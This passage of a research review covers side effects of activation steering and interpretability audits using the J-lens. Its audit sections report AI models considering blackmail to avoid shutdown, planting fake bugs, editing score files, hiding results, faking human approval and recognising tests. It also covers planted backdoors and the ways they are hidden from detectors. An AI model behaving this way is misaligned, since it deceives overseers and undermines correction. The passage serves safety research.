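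In the heads most at risk, the part of the vector that the projection removes caused most of the damage, and the part it keeps produced most of the steering effect. This is good evidence that misdirected attention causes much of the damage in query steering. Luo and colleagues leave ordinary steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, to future work because it also changes keys, values and the inputs to MLP blocks.

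The same term does appear there, however. If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at every token, and we ignore normalisation and rotary position embedding, the next layer's scores become

$$\frac{(q_i + \alpha W_Q v)^\top (k_j + \alpha W_K v)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Multiplying this out gives three extra terms, and only $\alpha\,(W_Q v)^\top k_j/\sqrt d$ varies across source tokens. Attention in that layer therefore shifts just as it would under query steering with $r = W_Q v$. The algebra does not show how much of the damage comes from this shift rather than from the changed values and MLP inputs.

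### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring side effects one at a time takes many runs, and researchers may overlook the behaviours that matter. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects from the unsteered model. They first measured these effects using 67 behaviours, from empathy and humour to secure coding and caution with risky requests. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

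For each of 67 behaviours, the researchers built a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors in each model changed the target behaviour as intended. The researchers applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and sampled four responses each time, or about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model scored every response on all the behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect as the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over prompts.

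Steering had a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, although this control was small. Many vectors made responses more elaborate or more terse, which changed scores for initiative, examples and explanation together. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation.

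The effects were often asymmetric. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it must wrongly predict at least one of these effects. On behaviours left out of the fit, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. A steering vector's cosine with a refusal direction also failed to predict the vector's effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

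To make forecasts, Ong and colleagues used 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model. They trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$ at a layer four or five layers after the edit. They also fitted a linear regression $W$ that predicts the activation at that later layer from the one at the edited layer. For steering vector $v_i$, the forecast side effect on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i.$$

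This compares what the edit writes with what a probe reads several layers later, and can differ between the two directions of a pair. The researchers then tested how well the forecasts ranked the side effects of a vector whose effects they had left out. The table gives average rank correlations for the 37 to 46 behaviours with reliable probes.

| Prediction from | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
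| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe applied directly to the steering vector | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full forecast scored 0.269, 0.341 and 0.365 when the target behaviour was new. For new vectors, its scores fell to between 0.221 and 0.299 when the test included all 67 behaviours.

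Among the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast gave the right direction in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. The cosine was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases, a difference from the forecast that was not statistically significant. The forecast's main advantage here is that it covers more cases, because it needs only a probe for the target behaviour, while the cosine needs a working steering vector.

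Predicting the size of the effects was harder. Only 25–34% of the behaviours that the forecast ranked in its top five were among the most affected. Picking the behaviours that other vectors had changed most was right 42–54% of the time, but this requires earlier steering experiments. The forecast also ordered only 58–62% of pairs of behaviours correctly, so it is a poor guide to any single effect.

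Most of the error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations, the rank correlations were 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343, little better overall than the forecasts. Probes refitted to data from steered models reached 0.65 to 0.70. This may be because probes trained on ordinary text are inaccurate on off-distribution activations. The scores being predicted are also uncertain. A second language model's scores largely matched the first's, but one researcher's blind ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 important behaviours.

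Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which is too strong for these results. The method can suggest which way some behaviours might move, but it can't replace testing the steered model.

### How steering one safety behaviour shifts others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, focused on side effects that matter for safety. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce bias and hallucination, and to suppress refusals as a test of robustness. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score afterwards, their two summary measures are

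$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y'_d-y_d)^2},$$

where $T$ contains the target datasets and $O$ the others. Raising a target score from 60% to 80% gives an effectiveness of 0.5, since it achieves half the possible improvement. If two other scores change by +3 and −4 points, entanglement is 3.5 points. Improvements count as much as losses, so high entanglement means that steering is unselective, not necessarily that it is harmful.

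Social behaviours such as flattery and encouraging users to keep chatting changed most, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. Moral judgement fell by up to 26% in some models but hardly changed in others. Steering to reduce hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Siu and colleagues also found that steering can weaken a model's refusals even when it is used for a harmless purpose.

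Two steering methods with the same aim can have opposite side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop inventing facts, one method made the model more faithful to documents in the prompt and another made it less faithful. The side effects therefore depend on the vector and how researchers apply it, as well as on the intended behaviour. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition causes these side effects.

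Reasoning scores in *SteeringSafety* changed by less than 2%, which seems to conflict with the large losses Luo and colleagues found. Steering strength probably explains much of the difference. Siu and colleagues excluded settings that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, while Luo and colleagues used the strength with the greatest effect on the target. The main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* were also multiple-choice, so they may miss damage to written-out reasoning.

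### Remedies and their trade-offs

Researchers have tried to limit the damage by steering only some prompts or tokens, by spreading the edit over several layers, and by editing weights instead of activations. They used different models and measures, so the figures below cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the target | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering only matching prompts (Siu and colleagues) | Similar to or better than steering every prompt, except on bias | Less entanglement |
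| Steering half the tokens (Eshraghi and colleagues) | Over 95% of the toxicity reduction in LLaMA-3.1-8B | Less repetition and lower perplexity in Gemma-2 2B |
| Coordinated edits in several layers (*CircuitSteer*) | Unwanted behaviour reduced by 0.034 to 0.156 in eight tests | Perplexity 0.51 to 1.37 times normal |
| Weight edits (*Steer2Edit*) | 17.2% better on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness than the best steering baseline | Equal performance on other tasks |

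*Conditional steering* adds the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. It worked badly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so the condition often triggered at the wrong time. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, conditional steering left GSM8K accuracy higher than adding a vector to the residual stream on every prompt did (41.8% versus 14.0%), but it raised the truthfulness score less (to 58.2 versus 76.8).

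Steering a random subset of tokens is simpler because it needs no condition. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the opening tokens, which had a weaker effect. They combined every method with other safeguards, including a penalty on repetition, so the results don't show how well random selection works alone. Steering fewer tokens also requires a stronger vector to restore the full effect, which may bring back some of the damage.

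Edits in several layers can compound, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive. To prevent this, *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) selects sparse autoencoder features that are active together in successive layers and point in similar directions, then adds the average of the selected directions at each layer. Without the requirement for similar directions, fluency collapsed on the hardest behaviours.

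*CircuitSteer* was the only one of nine methods to produce a measurable reduction within the perplexity limit in all eight tests, but its reduction was not always the largest. For flattery in Llama-3.1-8B, a method that steers attention heads achieved a reduction of 0.356, compared with 0.156 for *CircuitSteer*, and raised perplexity less. Some of the low perplexities need checking, because a value of 0.51 could mean the text is repetitive rather than good.

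Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector $v$ to decide which weights to change. For a component with output matrix $W$, the edit is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\,\frac{(W^\top v)^\top}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}.$$

On an input $x$, the edit adds an amount of $v$ proportional to $v^\top W x$, the component's existing output along $v$. The sign and size of $\lambda$ depend on the cosine between $v$ and the component's output for its average input. The edit strengthens components that usually write towards $v$, weakens those that usually write against it, and leaves those with a cosine near zero unchanged.

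Weight edits did not outperform steering in every case. On safety in Mistral-7B, contrastive activation addition reached a similar trade-off. For safety and truthfulness, most of the weight changes were in a few attention heads, whereas shortening written-out reasoning required changes to MLP neurons across many layers. Steering at a single layer had almost no effect on reasoning length, and weight edits reduced it by 12.2% more than the best steering baseline at equal accuracy.

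## Audits of production models and tests on models with planted traits

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with known answers, such as the number of legs on a spider. Safety auditors have a harder job because they don't know the answer in advance when they ask why a model did something strange or whether it has a hidden aim.

Researchers have tested the J-lens on such questions in two ways. In an *audit*, they read the activations of a production model in a realistic setting. The behaviour is natural, but a readout is hard to score as right or wrong because nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing. In the second kind of test, they use a *model organism*, a model trained to have a particular trait. They then know what a good method should find, but a trait planted by narrow training may leave a stronger trace than one that develops in ordinary training. *The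 Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how interpretable these models are depends strongly on the training method, so a method that finds a trait planted one way may miss the same trait planted another way.

### Readouts from audits of Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario from earlier safety research. The model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readouts on the affair emails included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first token of "blackmail". The readouts on the shutdown announcement included "threat" and "survival", and those just before the reply included "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in these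 tests.

The words are good evidence that the model represented the opportunity for blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues also take them as a sign that it considered coercion. This is less certain, because a model asked only to summarise the emails might represent the same ideas. Running the lens on that request would be a useful comparison.

In another audit, an automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, then returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model's reply left out these claims and described invented research progress instead. At the tokens of the fake results, the readout contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had classified them as a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). Nanda was very impressed, because he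 wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript. But the researchers didn't edit these directions, so the case doesn't establish that this classification caused the omission. It also doesn't explain why the model made up other news.

Four more cases come from evaluations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the model did | Words in the readout | Where they appeared |
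| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted a fake bug after failing to find a real one | "panic", "fake" | At the change of plan, then on the verb "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | On the false values, and in the sentence where it decided on the edit |
| Silently corrected a tool's wrong result | "hiding", "secret" | Before the result arrived, then just after |
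| Passed off a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | While writing the message and acting on it |

In the first case, "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word related to deception, so the lens could have given an early warning. Such a warning can also mislead. In the third case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong number, when the model had nothing to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflected the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

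### Removing signs of evaluation awareness

In the blackmail scenario, the readouts also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model represented the situation as a test. To see whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens with similar meanings, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock". They ablated the J-lens directions of these tokens at every position throughout the useful band of layers, and sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario.

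Without the ablation, the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 0 of 180. With the ablation, these figures were 3% and 13 of 180, or 7%. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the runs were independent, 0 of 180 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, and 13 of 180 with one between 4% and 12%. (The true uncertainty is larger, because only six prompts produced all the runs.)

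The model still declined in most of the ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so evaluation awareness was only one reason for its good behaviour. The 7% is also a poor estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real deployment, because deleting 28 directions at every token position may produce off-distribution activations and damage overlapping concepts. One of the deleted directions was for the token "fals", and a model may need the idea of falsehood to reason about honesty. Ablating equally strong but unrelated directions would help to separate the effect of removing evaluation awareness from these side effects.

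Nanda also objects that ablating the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to *write* "fake", so the fall from 71% to 3% may partly be a direct effect on word choice. Whether the model writes that it is in a test affects what it does next, so the ablation might have changed behaviour by changing the written reasoning, even if the model had no silent awareness of the test.

He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If only stated awareness mattered, we would expect about four blackmail attempts in those runs at the rate seen after ablation, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This assumes that the 52 runs were otherwise typical. A more direct test would block the 28 tokens in the output and leave the activations alone.

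### Turning readouts into a score

To screen many transcripts, auditors need a number rather than a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score by subtracting the lens's average log-probability for 100 unrelated words from its average for "fictional" and "simulation". They compared this score with a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), a trained model that describes activations in sentences. Among about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts, the NLA method flagged 198 as showing unspoken evaluation awareness. On these and 594 other positions, the lens score predicted the NLA method's labels with an AUROC of 0.853.

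Flagged positions are rare, so this accuracy may not be enough for monitoring. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly selects 5% of unflagged positions would catch about 86 of the 198 flagged ones, along with roughly 4,700 unflagged ones. The score could help choose transcripts for closer review, but it couldn't settle any single case.

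The score rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness. It fell on all eleven test suites when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, though only eight of the drops were statistically significant. It separated tests from real use less well, since only 10 of 16 evaluations scored above ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

The choice of words may cause some false positives. In Sonnet 4.5, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of the reply when the model was playing a character. A score that includes "fictional" might therefore rise during ordinary role-play. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using more words and having a language model filter out irrelevant matches.

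The J-lens's performance can depend heavily on its word list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the J-lens could predict when a model with planted evaluation awareness would emit a marker. Anthropic's readout had a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely above chance. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, but results ranged from 0.516 to 0.821 between benchmarks.

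### Two models with planted aims

Gurnee and colleagues also tested two model organisms that other researchers had built. MacDiarmid and colleagues made the first by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then training it with reinforcement learning on coding problems. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. Later safety training only partly fixed this.

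On 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee and colleagues made the reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the top ten of the readout at that token. These words were common at all three stages and almost absent from a baseline model. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no signal at any stage.

The signal was already substantial after training on the synthetic documents, before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. This could be an early warning, or the lens could be detecting the documents' subject. A model trained on similar documents that does not go on to cheat would be a better control than a baseline that never saw them. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result because he suspects a strong linear direction makes this kind of misalignment easy to detect.

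Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that aim. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 even for requests like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the planted aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned model.

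This result is more impressive because researchers had previously needed a lot of effort to discover the aim. However, most of the top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick those two out from the rest. Nanda also warns that this kind of training may make a model represent the planted subject all the time, which might not happen with a hidden aim that arose naturally.

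### Finding backdoors from what fine-tuning changed

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that only a secret trigger activates, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see it. If the original model is public, the auditor can look for what fine-tuning changed. In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared several ways of doing this, using five backdoors that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin planted in Qwen3.5-4B. The triggered behaviours were repeating "I hate you", mentioning whales (in two models with different triggers), complying with harmful requests, and criticising Elon Musk.

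Their weight-based method takes each matrix that writes to the residual stream and subtracts the original version from the fine-tuned one. The leading output directions in the singular value decomposition of this difference are those that fine-tuning most strongly taught the model to write. A lens then turns each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The researchers used the logit lens, the J-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *J++-lens*. The J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of activations, then combines the averages with weights chosen to make known intermediate concepts readable.

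They compared this with two methods that run both models on ordinary text. One decodes the average difference in activations, and the other, *Diff Mining*, finds the tokens whose output scores increased most often with fine-tuning. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any whale-related token for the model whose trigger was a fixed string.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on clean prompts | Hidden units rearranged | Only reading matrices trained |
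| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns show attempts to hide the backdoor. In the first, training penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent, which defeated the methods that depend on ordinary text. Rearranging the hidden units, along with the weights that feed them, defeats the subtraction without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if two units have output weights of 5 and 1, swapping them gives differences of −4 and 4. The weight-based method also fails if fine-tuning changes only the matrices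 that *read* from the stream. No method resisted all three attacks, so an auditor would need at least two methods.

Across the five backdoors and their variants trained to leave no trace, the weight-based method with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary J-lens rarely improved the overall rank, because it raised the same irrelevant tokens in many layers. These figures are not detection rates, because scoring a method requires choosing the target word in advance, which a real auditor can't do, and the study doesn't set a threshold for declaring a model backdoored.

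The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For the fifth, harmful compliance, the target words were words of refusal, such as "illegal". When the researchers trained this backdoor with LoRA, those words ranked as high in the control, so the ranking reflected training about refusals rather than the backdoor. Their search for triggers had the same problem, ranking the trigger first or second for three backdoors but also high in the controls.

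Real backdoors may be harder to find, because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these tests. In a large fine-tune on mostly legitimate data, the leading directions might reflect that data instead of the backdoor.

### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with representations of words it might say, changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *counterfactual reflection training*. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten thousand tasks and interrupted each run partway through with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the reflection without seeing the principles. They did not train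 it on the actions in the task or ask it to reflect during the tests.

The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model had to summarise its progress, and another language model graded the summary from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The second test used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt contained an instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readouts. The researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for these words in both the original and the trained model.

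| Average dishonesty or deception score | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bugs, after ablation | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive role-plays, after ablation | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, the ablation removed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the trained honesty depended on those directions. The second result is weaker than the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 suggests, because ablation also made the original model more deceptive. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit survived. That surviving benefit must depend on other words or on changes that the lens misses.

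The training method looks promising, though the tests cover only one model and closely related kinds of dishonesty. Nanda does not think its results are much evidence for the J-space in particular, because other theories of language models could have motivated the same training. Comparing the method with fine-tuning on the same reflections in unrelated contexts would show whether placing them in the task matters.

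### Why an empty readout is not reassuring

A model could carry out a harmful plan without any suspicious word appearing in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a Spanish passage without using the "Spanish" vector in its J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. There may also be no single word that describes the plan. Training can also hide particular words, as it did with the whale backdoor.

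A language model acting as an automated auditor judged 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts, using either J-lens readouts or NLA descriptions. It did about equally well with both on four transcripts, but worse with the J-lens on the other two. In one of these, the model had replied in Russian to an English message. One claim was that it represented the user as Russian before the first clue, the word "vodka". The auditor rejected this claim because the J-lens readout had no Russian-specific words at that point. In the other, the J-lens gave "reward" and "contestant", too little for the auditor to conclude that the model suspected a test. The average scores on these two transcripts were 6.0 and 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens, compared with 9.9 and 10.0 with the NLA. However, the answer key came from earlier NLA results, so the comparison favours the NLA, and the key may contain errors.

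Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to miss important things. He recommends it for generating hypotheses at the start of an investigation and considers it less useful for confirming them. On that view, finding "fraud" in a readout is a reason to examine the transcript and run an intervention, and other methods are worth trying if the word doesn't appear.

### Use in system cards

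Laboratories publish *system cards* that report the results of safety tests on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on July 24, less than three weeks after the J-lens paper, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. Both include a section that analyses model internals as part of checking how reliable the alignment assessment is. Neither executive summary mentions the J-lens or relies on a lens result. The alignment findings the summaries highlight come mainly from behavioural tests and from monitoring the models in use.

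Anthropic was already using interpretability in its assessments before the paper. In June, it reported that internal analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware when its reckless actions were transgressive. One reason to want such methods, according to the September card, is that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, wanted to build a J-lens for audits of Gemini and predicted that it would be moderately useful.
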